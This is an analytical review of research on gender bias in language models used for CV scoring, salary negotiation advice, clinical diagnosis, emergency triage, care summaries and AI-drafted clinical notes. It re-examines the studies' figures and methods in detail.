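The Bocconi team tested whether an employer could correct the scores with an instruction in the prompt. Asking the models to be gender-neutral changed almost nothing. When asked to favour women, the models overcorrected by more than 20% of the score, over seven times the original 2.7% penalty, according to Carrasco Farré. The instruction to favour women also raised their scores in every kind of occupation, including those where they already had an advantage.

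The failure of the neutral instruction is unsurprising. When Neplenbroek and colleagues asked for fair advice, the number of significant salary gaps also stayed the same. If a model could not detect that gender had influenced a score, it could not correct for it. Carrasco Farré says that in his experience many companies rely on such instructions to correct bias, so their failure here may be the study's most useful result for deployers.

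More detail about the applicant reduced bias in the writing but not in the scoring. Economists distinguish two reasons for treating equally qualified people differently. In statistical discrimination, an employer who lacks information about the applicant relies on the group average instead, so better information should reduce the bias. In taste-based discrimination, the employer prefers one group, and more information doesn't help. *JobFair* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) uses this kind of distinction to build a test of gender bias in hiring, with real, anonymised CVs from healthcare, finance and construction.

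By that standard, the bias in writing looks mostly statistical, but the bias in scoring does not. The conclusion about scoring is less secure, because a model has no tastes in the ordinary sense and a fuller education section doesn't show whether an applicant will stay for five years or take parental leave. If the model's training data link those outcomes to gender, the model may still be using gender as a proxy for information that the CV doesn't contain.

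### Why earlier audits found a preference for women

Several earlier audits found that models favour women. In 2024, Wang and colleagues reported a "reverse" bias, against men. In 2025, An, Huang and colleagues (not the team that tested first names in biographies) reported in *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models* that women received higher scores than men with the same qualifications. Five models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, had scored about 361,000 CVs. In their summary for VoxDev, *AI in hiring*, they stress that Black men were at a disadvantage, so an average for all men would have hidden the group that fared worst.

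Carrasco Farré thinks the Bocconi results explain why earlier studies contradicted each other, because the penalties for women and for men cancel out. This can account for some of the disagreement, since an audit with many nurses and few electricians would find a preference for women, and one with the opposite mix would find a preference for men. Lippens had already found the same pattern in 2024, when gender bias in ChatGPT's ratings of CVs appeared in jobs that were atypical for the applicant's gender.

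But the mix of occupations can't explain every result. In *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, Rozado (2026) tested 22 models on 70 professions and found that all 22 chose women more often than men. Each model received a job description and two CVs for the same profession, one with a man's first name and one with a woman's, and had to choose the better candidate. Rozado then swapped the names and asked again, so that each CV appeared under both names. In 30,690 valid decisions, the models chose the woman 56.9% of the time.

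This design allows a simple calculation. If a model picks the same CV both times, it chooses one woman and one man, which adds nothing to the imbalance. Only pairs in which the choice follows the name can create one. For women to win 56.9% of decisions, pairs in which the woman won both times must outnumber pairs in which the man did by about 14% of all pairs. Random variation would add equally to both kinds, so it can't be the cause. (Rozado's significance test counts every decision twice, once as a woman chosen and once as a man rejected. Counting each decision once lowers the test statistic from 34 to about 24, which is still far beyond chance.)

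Rozado's other experiments help to show where the preference comes from:

| What the model received | Result |
|---|---|
| Two CVs with a man's and a woman's first name | Woman chosen in 56.9% of decisions |
| The same, with gender also stated in a separate field | Stronger preference for women |
| "Candidate A" for the man and "Candidate B" for the woman | Several models slightly preferred A |
| The same labels, alternated between men and women | No gender difference |
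| One CV at a time, to rate from 1 to 10 | Women slightly higher, by a negligible amount |
| Two CVs, one with pronouns after the name | Candidate with pronouns slightly more likely to win |

The preference disappeared when the models had no information about gender, so it came from the names and not from the CVs. It also nearly disappeared when the same models rated the same CVs one at a time, which is the most important result for explaining the disagreement. Rozado had expected this, reasoning that a direct comparison brings out preferences that separate ratings hide.

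One plausible mechanism is tie-breaking. Two CVs for the same profession may be so close that a model would give both an 8, and if it has to choose between them, it may use the name. If models always chose the woman in a tie and ignored gender otherwise, ties in about 14% of pairs would be enough to produce the whole effect. Position can also break a tie, and most of the 22 models substantially preferred the candidate listed first. Swapping the names keeps this preference from distorting Rozado's gender comparison, but it can still affect the choice when a company submits each pair of CVs only once.

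Models may also recognise such a comparison as a test of fairness, as Vohra and Ravikiran found with applications identical except for the names. Rozado's pairs contained two different CVs, which makes the purpose less obvious. Training against bias may still have taught models to favour women when comparing a man and a woman side by side. The results in the table are compatible with both this explanation and tie-breaking.

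Forcing a model to choose between candidates can produce extreme results when little besides gender distinguishes them. In 2025, researchers gave several models job adverts and asked whether to call back a man or an equally qualified woman. Women received 1.4% of the callbacks from one model and 87.3% from another. The choices also tended to follow gender stereotypes in the adverts, though less so when the researchers told the model to take on a less agreeable personality. A claim about which gender "AI" prefers therefore needs to name the model.

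Audits that score CVs separately have tended to find much smaller differences. *FAIRE* (2025) found that the direction varied by profession and model. GPT-4o slightly favoured men in IT and women in human resources, and the gaps for Llama 3.3 70B were no larger than 0.08 points when only the name signalled gender. GPT-4o-mini gave nearly every CV a lower score once the CV included a gender cue. In human resources, men's scores fell by 0.52 and women's by 0.34. Comparing only the women's CVs with the originals would have suggested a bias against women, although the model favoured them over men by 0.18. Tonneau and colleagues found the same problem with names in requests for advice.

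The studies also differ in the age of the models and the origin of the CVs. An, Huang and colleagues tested models that are now old, as did Rozado, and in both studies the gender label was independent of the text. Rozado instructed the models that wrote the CVs to leave out gender cues. Those two audits could therefore measure the effect of the label but not of gendered wording, which the Bocconi study found to work against women in male-dominated jobs. This may be the main reason to trust the newer Bocconi study more as a guide to what happens when applicants write their CVs with a model. Rozado's results are closer to actual use when an employer compares two candidates side by side.

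### Advice on what to ask for

A model can also affect pay by advising the applicant, even if no employer uses it. In *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles*, Born, Curhan and Bowles (2026) sent models 86,000 requests for help with a job negotiation. The candidates had the same qualifications and kind of job, and differed only in gender.

Their first study, which was exploratory, used 6,000 open-ended requests modelled on those that managers had made to a negotiation coach in executive courses. The candidates were 35- or 45-year-old marketing managers, IT managers or management consultants, and each stated their gender outright. Men received higher salary recommendations in all six combinations of age and job, by $2,408 on average.

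The second study was preregistered and used 80,000 requests, split equally among Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4-mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.5 Flash. This time only first names and pronouns indicated gender. All four models recommended higher pay for men. The gap was $1,594 for Llama and $15,915 for Claude, and it averaged $5,820 across the four models.

That average is misleading because Claude alone accounts for about two thirds of it, and Born and colleagues sensibly advise against relying on it. Without Claude, the other three models average about $2,450, and none of them can exceed about $4,200. The models' agreement in direction is more convincing than any single figure. One model's result is also a poor guide to a related model's. In the Bocconi study, GPT 5.4 went against the trend when names signalled gender, but GPT-5.4-mini gave women lower targets here. The two studies covered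 different jobs, which may partly explain the difference.

These gaps are much larger than the roughly $100 gap that Neplenbroek and colleagues found with detailed salary questions that did not mention gender directly. Born and colleagues gave the models a name and pronouns and, at least in the first study, deliberately little else. People who ask for advice in a sentence or two also give little detail, so the test is realistic, but a detailed request might well produce a smaller gap.

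The models also recommended a wider range of acceptable salaries for men. Claude's range was $60,596 wide for men and $53,704 wide for women, and GPT-5.4-mini's was $57,618 wide for men and $55,093 wide for women.

The advice to women and men differed in more than money. In the first study, it covered the usual topics, such as health insurance and pensions, about equally, but the less standard suggestions differed. Women received 80% of the mentions of childcare support and 69% of those of parental leave, while men received 89% of the mentions of client engagement and 61% of those of stock options. These percentages are shares of mentions, not of people, so eight mentions of childcare support to women and two to men would be enough to produce the 80% figure.

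The second study avoids this problem because every model had to rank the same 25 negotiable terms. Ten ranked higher for women and fourteen for men, and only wellness programmes showed no significant difference. Remote work leaned most towards women, with an odds ratio of 2.32. If remote work had a 50% chance of ranking above a given position for a man, it would have about a 70% chance for a woman. Parental leave (2.26) and flexible hours (1.61) came next. Stock options (0.61) and help with relocation (0.63) leaned most towards men, and a salary increase (0.75) also ranked higher for them.

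Born and colleagues then asked 500 American adults how strongly they associated each term with a traditional breadwinner or a traditional caregiver. The more people linked a term to caregiving, the more the models prioritised it for women (absolute correlation 0.71). The differences therefore follow a stereotype that people recognise.

Nothing in the requests mentioned children, family or preferences, so the model relied on a group average when a follow-up question was possible. This produces a worse agenda for a woman without children who wants to become a director, and for a father who wants parental leave. Some of the advice could still be defended as useful personalisation, since if more women than men want flexible hours, mentioning flexibility more often to women will suit more users. That defence is weaker for salary. A lower figure might be a fair prediction of what women in that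 job earn, but someone asking what salary to aim for needs a target that doesn't build in underpayment.

The study used only typically White names, and it measured the advice, not what users did with it. Born and colleagues say that showing an effect on careers would require evidence on behaviour over time. They also point out that percentage raises make small initial differences grow. An applicant who started $2,408 lower and received the same 3% annual raise as everyone else would earn about $115,000 less over 30 years. This illustration assumes that the employer would have paid the higher figure in full and that no later promotion or new job closed the gap.

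### Why audits of decisions miss advice

An audit of a hiring system compares decisions, such as who passed the screening or what salary the employer offered, so it can miss bias in the advice applicants received beforehand. Suppose a chatbot tells a man to ask for $150,000 and an equally qualified woman to ask for $147,500, and the employer gives both what they asked for. The employer's records would show no biased decision, and any later pay gap would look like the result of the woman's own request.

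The employer can't test for this because it doesn't know which applicants asked a chatbot or what they typed. The developer of a general chat assistant has the conversations but usually doesn't know how the negotiation ended. There is no selection rate, so nobody can compute an impact ratio. The applicant sees only one answer and would have to repeat the request under another name, as Horsburgh did, to notice a difference.

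Salary is easier to check because it is a number. Born and colleagues argue that pay transparency has made differences in salary more visible, while flexible hours or a chance to lead a project usually depend on individual discretion. Each recommendation, such as a suggestion to ask about parental leave, can also look helpful on its own, so the bias appears only when a tester compares thousands of answers to women and men.

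Paired tests also work for advice, but the organisation offering the advice has to run them and compare the content of the answers. A test that recorded only whether the assistant gave salary advice would show no difference between the paired prompts.

### What happens to real applicants

All the gaps in this section come from experiments. Antipov notes that the Bocconi study used English text and the American labour market, and that it doesn't prove employers are rejecting women at the rates in its simulation. Bot Mutiny adds that the researchers did not track actual hiring outcomes or measure lost wages. Rozado, who used invented CVs, and Born and colleagues, who used invented candidates, did not measure these either.

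Several things could make the real effect smaller. A recruiter may read the CVs that a model scored low, or may ignore the scores. Applicants edit their drafts and get advice from friends. Real candidates also differ far more than the matched CVs in these tests, so fewer decisions are close enough for a slight bias to change them.

The effect could also be larger, because many employers may use the same model and so reject the same people, whereas a human recruiter with a small bias affects only one company's applicants. A woman applying for jobs as an electrician could then face the same small penalty at every company, and trying another employer would help less than it does now. VoxDev estimates that such biases could affect the job prospects of hundreds of thousands of workers, but that is also a projection from experiments.

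Researchers often test general-purpose models because they can't get access to the products that employers buy. Brookings' *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening* argues that simulations with open models can approximate proprietary hiring tools because those tools also use language models. This is a reasonable starting point, but a product may add its own instructions, filters and scoring rules, and the experiments on instructions and formats show how much these can change the result.

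Measuring the real effect would require records of which applicants a model scored, how the recruiter used the score, and who received an offer and at what salary. Even finding out which applicants were scored can be hard. More than 15,000 people have joined *Mobley v. Workday*, an American lawsuit about age bias in hiring software. Workday, which makes the software, says there is no evidence that its AI scored most of them, according to Bot Mutiny.

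## Diagnosis, triage and medical records

An employer should reach the same decision about an applicant whatever their gender, but a doctor should sometimes treat patients differently because of their sex. The same pain can come from an ovary in one patient and a testicle in another, and some illnesses are several times more common in one sex. A medical model that ignored sex would make mistakes. A model should use the sex in the patient's record when it is relevant to the illness, and should not infer one when the record doesn't give it.

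Tests are harder to design when a diagnosis that changes with the patient's sex may be right in both cases. Most researchers avoid this problem by excluding cases in which sex matters. For example, *Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) excludes from its gender tests any case containing words such as "pregnancy", "prostate" or "thyroid". This makes the results easier to interpret, but a model that always ignored sex would pass the tests.

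Asking the model when sex matters doesn't work well either. Liu, Ke and colleagues (2025), in *Gender Bias in Large Language Models for Healthcare*, gave six models 117 diagnostic puzzles from a medical journal and told each model to act as a female doctor, a male doctor or a doctor of unspecified gender. In more than 90% of cases, each model's diagnosis was either correct in all three roles or wrong in all three. The researchers also asked whether the patient's gender was relevant. The doctor's gender has no bearing on that question, but Llama 3.1 8B gave the same answer in all three roles for only 59% of cases, and Gemini 2.5 Pro for 81%.

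### Guessing the sex of an undescribed patient

Tsintsiper, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Presence of Sex Bias in Clinical Reasoning*, wrote 50 short cases from 44 medical specialties in which the patient's sex should make no difference to the initial diagnosis. They removed every sign of sex and made four models answer "male" or "female", ten times per case. Then they repeated the test with "abstain" as a third option. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so they are now old. These are the results at temperature 0.5:

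| Model | "Female" when forced to choose | Abstained when allowed | Still said "female" | Still said "male" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 70% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| DeepSeek | 61% | 58% | 22% | 20% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59% | 84% | 12% | 4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 36% | 80% | 10% | 10% |

Tsintsiper and colleagues give margins of error of about four points for the forced choice. They base these on 500 answers per model, but the answers come from only 50 cases. If the sample size is closer to 50, the 95% range runs from about 47 to 75% for DeepSeek and from 45 to 73% for Claude, so neither has a clear lean. GPT-4o mini's lean towards women and Gemini's towards men remain clear after this correction.

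The results by specialty are more extreme. All four models answered "female" every time for psychiatry, rheumatology and haematology, and "male" every time for cardiology and urology. (According to the paper's discussion, models often labelled cardiology patients female, which contradicts its results.) However, the 50 cases cover 44 specialties, so at least 38 specialties have only one case. The psychiatry result may therefore be based on one invented patient, and another psychiatric case might have produced a different answer.

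Tsintsiper and colleagues argue that real differences in illness rates between men and women can't explain such uniform answers. Depression and anxiety are about 1.5 to 2 times as common in women, so the researchers would expect a model that reflected this to call some of the patients men. But a model that has to give one answer may always choose the more likely gender, just as someone betting on a coin that lands heads 60% of the time does best by always calling heads. The uniform answers therefore don't show that the model overestimates how many psychiatric patients are women. Whatever the explanation, the resulting record is wrong for a male psychiatric patient.

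Gemini called most patients men when it had to choose a sex, but when it could abstain, it named a sex in 20% of its answers and split those evenly between men and women. GPT-4o mini always abstained when it could, which Tsintsiper and colleagues suggest may be excessive caution that makes the model uninformative. That criticism seems mistaken, because the cases contained no information about sex and abstaining was the right answer to all of them. It would be a problem if a model also abstained when the record states the patient's sex, and detecting that takes a test that includes both cases that state the sex and cases that don't.

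Real notes often contain social details that work as cues to gender. For *Investigating Gender Stereotypes in Large Language Models via Social Determinants of Health*, Ngo, Bazoge and colleagues (2026) reduced 958 notes from a French university hospital to facts such as job, marital status, smoking and drinking. Because French job titles usually mark gender ("infirmier" is a male nurse, "infirmière" a female one), they rewrote the titles to cover both. Nine models then rated each patient from 1 (female) to 7 (male), with 4 for uncertain.

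Most models associated manual workers with men and clerical and service employees with women. They also tended to rate retired people, smokers and drinkers as men, and students as women. Three models adapted for medicine gave ratings slightly further from "uncertain" than the general models they came from, so medical training does not necessarily reduce guessing.

Ngo and colleagues give each model a score, which is the typical distance of its ratings from 4, with a plus sign if the ratings lean male overall and a minus sign if they lean female. Llama 3.1 8B scored +2.25 out of a possible 3, which the paper describes as a confident and consistent bias towards men. But the score can't establish that a bias is consistent, and is better read as a measure of how readily a model guesses. A model that gave 51% of patients a 7 and the other 49% a 1 would score +3, although it hardly favours either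 gender.

People also guess gender. When nine students at a French university did the same task on 100 notes, five relied on stereotypes and four mostly stayed neutral. The models may also have been right more often than not, since most building workers are men. But a hospital doesn't need to guess, because it can look up the patient's recorded sex or ask.

### Different diagnoses for men and women

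In a third experiment, Tsintsiper and colleagues stated the patient's sex and asked the models for the five most likely diagnoses in order. They ran each version ten times, combined the ten lists into one, and compared the woman's list with the man's. At temperature 0.5, the two lists differed by at least one diagnosis in 58% of cases for DeepSeek and Gemini, 66% for Claude and 78% for GPT-4o mini.

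These figures don't isolate the effect of sex, because the researchers never compared two lists for the same sex to measure the noise floor. The results at other temperatures suggest that noise caused many of the differences:

| Model | Lists differ at temperature 0.2 | At 0.5 | At 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 62% | 78% | 90% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54% | 66% | 80% |
| DeepSeek | 62% | 58% | 74% |
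| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 66% | 58% | 72% |

Raising the temperature doesn't change the patient, so for GPT-4o mini and Claude at least, the rise must be partly noise. The 58 to 78% is therefore best treated as a rough upper limit on the effect of sex. An analyst could use the existing answers to test how much sex mattered by pooling the twenty lists for each case, dealing them at random into two groups of ten, and counting how often the groups' combined lists differ. If random groups differ almost as often as the women's and men's lists do, sex made little difference.

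The lists were also more alike than the percentages suggest. Tsintsiper and colleagues measured overlap by dividing the number of diagnoses the two lists shared by the number of distinct diagnoses across both. Two lists of five that share four diagnoses contain six distinct ones, so they score 4/6, or 0.67. (The paper's example gives 0.80 for four shared diagnoses, which two lists of five can't produce.) The models averaged 0.66 to 0.78 at temperature 0.5, so a typical pair differed in about one diagnosis out of five. That difference may be trivial if it is in the fifth diagnosis, but not if, as in the paper's illustration of a mismatch, the man's list included a blood clot in the lung and the woman's had a panic attack instead.

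The abstract also says that letting models abstain doesn't remove the differences in diagnosis. The experiments didn't test this, because the diagnosis prompts stated the patient's sex and so gave the models nothing to abstain from.

### The same headache at different levels of urgency

*Gender-Dependent Diagnostic Substitution in LLM Medical Triage* (Wong, 2026) uses a case in which the patient's sex does matter for the diagnosis. The patient has a two-week headache that painkillers don't relieve, with blurred vision, morning nausea and spots before the eyes. These symptoms suggest raised pressure inside the skull. Possible causes include a tumour and idiopathic intracranial hypertension (IIH), which is five to nine times as common in women as in men and mostly affects women of childbearing age.

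Wong changed only the patient's age and gender, and ran each version 30 times on three of the cheaper models available in mid-2026. The models had to choose between the emergency department, a doctor's appointment and self-care. This is how often they chose the emergency department:

| Patient | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman, 25 | 0% | 7% | 7% |
| Man, 25 | 23% | 97% | 67% |
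| Woman, 38 | 0% | 100% | 73% |
| Man, 38 | 33% | 100% | 93% |
| Gender unstated, 38 | 17% | 100% | 100% |
| Woman, 65 | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Man, 65 | 90% | 100% | 100% |

The gaps for Claude and GPT-5.4-mini at age 25 are too large to be noise, given how much the answers varied across the 30 repeats of each version. Wong attributes the gaps to diagnostic substitution. On this account, the model settles on IIH because the patient is a young woman, then recommends an appointment, as is usual for IIH. For a man, it gives more weight to a tumour and recommends the emergency department. IIH is rare at 65, which would explain why the gap disappeared at that age. The models rated the symptoms about equally severe throughout, between 7 and 9 out of 10.

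Gemini's answers for 38-year-olds fit this account best, since it diagnosed IIH in all 30 women but only 8 of the 30 men. The other results fit less well. Claude mentioned IIH for all the 25-year-old men and women, but it also listed a possible tumour or other mass for 97% of the men. GPT-5.4-mini named IIH for 67% of the young women and 53% of the young men, and this 13-point difference can't account for a 60-point gap in emergency advice. Claude diagnosed IIH in 87% of the 38-year-old women but still sent all of them to the emergency department.

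The suspected diagnosis probably causes part of the gap in urgency, but Wong never varied it separately. A tester could give the man's and the woman's versions the same suspected diagnosis and see whether the gap remains, or ask for the urgency before the diagnosis.

When gender was unstated, Claude and GPT-5.4-mini sent every patient to the emergency department. Gemini sent 17%, which lay between its rates for women and men, though with 30 runs it is not clearly different from either. Gemini diagnosed IIH in 93% of these patients, about as often as it did for women. Wong left gender out only for 38-year-olds, for whom Claude had shown no gender gap, so the study doesn't show what leaving it out would do for the 25-year-olds.

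No doctors judged the case, so it isn't certain whether the models understated the urgency for women or overstated it for men. Wong argues that all these patients need urgent investigation because untreated IIH can cause permanent loss of sight. Doctors also can't be confident of the diagnosis until they have ruled out a tumour or a clot, because "idiopathic" means that the cause is unknown. But a "doctor's appointment" could mean the same afternoon or next month, and many of the answers for women called for urgent evaluation, so the models may have treated the women's cases as more urgent than the table suggests.

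It is useful for deployers to assess diagnosis and urgency separately. A model's output can correctly give idiopathic intracranial hypertension (IIH) as a young woman's probable diagnosis and still be wrong to send her home to wait for an appointment. An audit of diagnoses alone would probably approve the answer, since the diagnosis is reasonable for her.

### Thousands of emergency cases

In *EQUITRIAGE*, Young and Matthews (2026) built 9,368 emergency cases from the records of a Boston hospital. Each case included the patient's age, complaint, vital signs and medication, plus an invented first name. For all but 22 cases, they also wrote a second version with the other gender and a new name. Five models then rated each patient's urgency on a five-level scale from resuscitation to not urgent.

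A flip here means that the two versions received different levels. The middle columns follow from the paper's flip rates and its ratios of flips against women to flips against men:

| Model | Flip rate | Less urgent as a woman | Less urgent as a man | Flip rate without name, age and gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% | 8.2% | 3.8% | 11.9% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 11.7% | 6.7% | 5.0% | 0.5% |
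| GPT-4.1-Nano | 9.9% | 5.2% | 4.7% | 4.8% |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 12.7% | 6.1% | 6.6% | 13.5% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 43.8% | 21.0% | 22.8% | 63.5% |

Young and Matthews decided in advance to attribute flip rates below 5% to chance. They conclude that all five models are sensitive to gender because each exceeded that limit. But they measured chance variation only for Gemini, which gave a different level in 2 of 499 identical reruns.

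The last column is a second check on noise. Removing the name, age and gender should have made the two versions of a case identical, so any remaining flips should be noise. Young and Matthews use this column to test whether hiding gender helps, and report that hiding it failed for DeepSeek, Mistral and Nemotron. A simpler reading is that these three models often give different answers to identical text. Removing the patient's age may make a model less certain, so the noise could be lower for complete cases. Even so, Nemotron's 43.8% is weak evidence that it responds to gender at all.

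The direction of the flips is more informative than the flip rate. DeepSeek rated the woman's version less urgent in 8.2% of pairs and the man's in 3.8%, a difference of 4.4 points, which is too large to be due to chance. Gemini had a surplus of 1.7 points against women. Nemotron had a surplus of 1.8 points against men, which is easy to overlook because its flip rate was so high. The small surpluses for GPT-4.1-Nano and Mistral could be due to chance.

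Young and Matthews describe their effects as much larger than those in an earlier study of emergency admissions in Bordeaux, where identical cases received a less severe score about 2.1% more often when the patient was described as a woman. However, they are comparing a difference with ratios such as 2.15 to 1. If the Bordeaux figure is in percentage points, it falls between Gemini's difference of 1.7 points and DeepSeek's 4.4.

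Chest pain produced the clearest bias. DeepSeek rated the woman less urgent in 91 pairs and the man less urgent in 10, and Gemini's ratio was nearly five to one. Hospitals have long had a similar problem, giving women with heart attacks slower and less thorough care than men.

The age pattern was less familiar. Gemini's bias against women was strongest above 65 and absent below 45, whereas Wong found the largest gaps at 25 and none at 65. These results are compatible because Wong's case involves an illness of younger women, while the Boston cases cover every kind of complaint. But a tester who ran only one of these studies would have drawn the wrong conclusion about which women are at risk.

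Young and Matthews also reran Gemini with only the gender altered, or only the name. Each change flipped about 19% of cases, compared with 11.7% when both were altered together. A change of hosting service may well account for most of the flips in these reruns. The original answers came from one service and the reruns from another, and even replacing "Keisha" with "Aaliyah" flipped 18.5%. Young and Matthews suggest instead that the model's answers are more stable when name and gender match.

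Telling the models in the prompt to ignore demographics reduced Gemini's bias against women without affecting its accuracy, but raised Mistral's flip rate from 12.7% to 34.3% and GPT-4.1-Nano's from 9.9% to 38.1%. Asking for step-by-step reasoning made all five models agree less with the hospital's triage. Gemini then put 93% of patients in the resuscitation category, which would make its ratings useless for deciding whom to treat first.

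DeepSeek's bias appeared only when the researchers compared two versions of the same patient. A common check on group averages would have missed it. Among patients DeepSeek rated equally urgent, almost equal shares of women and men were later admitted to hospital, with a largest gap of 1.3 percentage points. By that measure, DeepSeek tied with Gemini as the fairest of the five models.

These cases left out much of what a triage nurse observes, such as how a patient looks, walks and breathes. None of the five models was a frontier model by late 2026. All five agreed only moderately with the hospital's decisions and rarely used the most urgent level without step-by-step prompting.

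Summaries of this field can make gender bias look more uniform than it is. Wong cites a 2025 review, *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models*, for the claim that over 90% of the models evaluated were biased, while Young and Matthews cite it for the claim that 93.7% of its 24 studies reported gender bias. No whole number of studies out of 24 gives 93.7%, so the figure presumably covers only those that examined gender. The share of studies reporting bias also doesn't measure how large the bias was or which way it went. Of the three Chinese models tested in *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* (2025), Qwen was the one that suggested women needed less pain medication.

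### Comparison with doctors

Gourabathina and colleagues tested whether changing the gender cues in a patient's case affects doctors' decisions less than models'. They used patients' posts from an online medical forum, messages from cancer patients, and two sets of exam-style cases. GPT-4o rewrote each text with the patient's gender swapped, and again with all signs of gender removed. Ten doctors and five models then answered three questions about each patient: whether to manage the problem at home, whether to see a clinician, and whether to order a test or referral. The majority view of three doctors on the original text counted as the right answer.

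An earlier test set, *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025), used the same method, with the instruction to remove the gender markers and change nothing else. Removing gender didn't make the answers more accurate in the comparison with doctors. GPT-4o was right about whether a patient needed to be seen in 96.4% of the original cases, 89.6% after the gender was swapped and 88.1% after it was removed.

The two gender changes lowered accuracy by an average of 15.0 percentage points for a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, 10.4 for Qwen2.5-32B, 3.4 for GPT-4o, 3.3 for MedGemma-27B and 2.2 for Llama 3.3 70B. The doctors' accuracy also fell by about 2.2 points. Gourabathina and colleagues' conclusion that models are more sensitive than doctors to gender therefore holds clearly for two of the five models, but Llama lost no more accuracy than the doctors did.

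The doctors' small loss may not be a response to gender. The researchers scored each doctor's answers against a majority that included the answers on the original texts but not those on the rewritten texts, so some loss would appear even if the gender change had no effect. Restricting the analysis to cases where the doctors' majority view stayed the same selects the cases on which the doctors were steady, so it can't fairly compare their steadiness with the models'. It does give a fairer picture of the models, whose answers still changed often on those cases.

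Most of the changes had no consistent direction. After the swap, the models generally worked about equally well for women and men, except MedGemma, which was less accurate for women than for men when judging whether a patient needed to be seen. This suggests instability more than skew. When the researchers instead added a few hedges or intensifiers to patients' messages, GPT-4o and Qwen lost more accuracy than they had under the gender changes. That comparison is rough because only the forum posts and cancer messages had these versions. Yang and colleagues found a similar pattern with paraphrased medical questions, where swapping gender had little more effect than any other rewording.

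The DeepSeek figures deserve little weight because, even before the rewriting, the model scored lower on all three questions than it would have by always giving the more common answer, which would have scored about 84 to 86%. All five models are well behind the best current models.

### Care summaries and notes from AI scribes

A biased description can affect care even if no model makes a medical decision. *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (Rickman, 2025) took the care records of 617 older people from a London council, swapped the gender in each, and had models summarise both versions. Google's Gemma described men's needs more directly, mentioned their physical and mental health more, and played down women's needs more often. Meta's Llama 3 showed no gender difference on any measure. Both models date from 2024.

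If a social worker decides on support after reading only the summary, a woman described as "managing" may get fewer hours of help than a man described as "disabled". Rickman measured the wording, not the decisions, so this is a risk inferred from an experiment. Because the two models differed, a council can choose the one without this bias.

All the results on diagnosis, triage and care summaries come from simulations, and no patient received care on the basis of the models' answers. But clinicians already use AI scribes with real patients. A scribe records the consultation, transcribes it and drafts a medical note for the clinician to check and sign.

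Clinicians interviewed for *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* (2026) reported finding incorrect pronouns, misspelled names and statements attributed to the wrong speaker in AI-drafted notes. One draft gave a patient their spouse's transplant history. Another included a discussion of someone else's chemotherapy, because a nurse had come in to talk about it. In *Physician Perspectives on Ambient AI Scribes* (2025), one physician described speaking a line to the scribe before entering the room so that it would get the pronouns right, because they were harder to change afterwards.

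A scribe would need this help because a doctor and patient call each other "you", so a recording of the two of them may contain no pronoun for the patient. Unless the scribe also receives the patient's record, the model has to guess when it writes "she reports" or "he denies". If a male patient's wife is in the room, the only "she" in the recording may refer to her. Kumar and colleagues showed that models tend to repeat a pronoun they have just seen for somebody else, which could lead the scribe to write "she" for the patient. Nobody has shown that this causes the errors clinicians report, but a developer could test it with recordings that differ only in the companion's gender.

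*From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation*, a review of how scribes work, identifies two weaknesses that would make such mistakes more likely. The software can confuse speakers, and the model that writes the note can fill gaps with familiar clinical patterns. The review adds that a fluent note discourages careful checking. A wrong pronoun in such a note is easy to miss, and the next model to read the record will treat it as stated gender.

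The interviews show that wrong pronouns occur, but not how often. Medical Economics (2026) describes a broader evaluation of errors, in which physicians reviewed 356 of the 7,545 notes drafted by a scribe. They found omissions in 18% of the notes, invented content in 11.5% and accidental inclusions in 9.3%, though 94.7% had no significant errors. These categories don't separate out wrong pronouns, and a reviewer might well classify one as insignificant. Pollet, Adler-Milstein and colleagues (2025) studied safety problems that clinicians had raised in feedback at a large American hospital system, and concluded that transcription errors may put patients at risk. Voluntary feedback can reveal serious problems but misses errors that nobody noticed.

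*What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* found that clinicians frequently change details such as names, doses and test results in the drafts. An error in a draft may therefore never reach the record, or may reach it without harming the patient. The evidence on pronouns covers only errors in drafts. A hospital could learn more by comparing the pronouns in its drafts with those in the signed notes and those patients use for themselves.

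### Transgender and nonbinary patients

The tests of diagnosis and triage described so far treat patients as either men or women. Tsintsiper and colleagues acknowledge that their test doesn't cover gender identity, intersex patients or people whose recorded sex has changed. The usual paired test, which swaps "man" for "woman", is unsuitable for these patients because it doesn't test whether a model can handle a record in which gender and anatomy have to be considered separately.

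A transgender man may need cervical screening, and a transgender woman may need prostate care. Hormone treatment can change which blood results are normal. Correct treatment therefore depends on the patient's organs and medication. The pronouns in the note depend on what the patient has said. If the record has only a single field marked "M" or "F", the model has to infer some of this information.

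Ngo and colleagues illustrate the danger of stereotypes with a model that suggested a menstrual problem for a patient recorded as male. That is an error for most men but a sensible possibility for some transgender men, so testers should not always mark it wrong. A filter that deleted every such suggestion would make the model look more accurate but leave those patients worse off. A better test would include cases that state both the patient's gender and the relevant anatomy, and check that the model uses each correctly.

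Gourabathina and colleagues came closest to testing models on nonbinary patients when they removed gender from patient cases. The rewritten cases refer to the patient as "they", so a model can't distinguish them from notes about someone who uses that pronoun. GPT-4o was less accurate about who needed to be seen in these cases, which suggests that nonbinary patients could also get worse advice. This evidence is indirect, because the text no longer gave the patient's sex and rewriting alone may have caused part of the loss in accuracy.

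A much larger simulation did include LGBTQIA+ patients. In *Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models*, Omar, Soffer and colleagues tested nine models on emergency cases, changing the social labels but not the clinical details. The final version, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, covered 1,000 cases, 32 variations of each and more than 1.7 million answers. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that the models recommended mental health assessments for LGBTQIA+ groups about six to seven times as often as for others. The pattern appeared in all nine models, and clinical guidelines didn't justify it.

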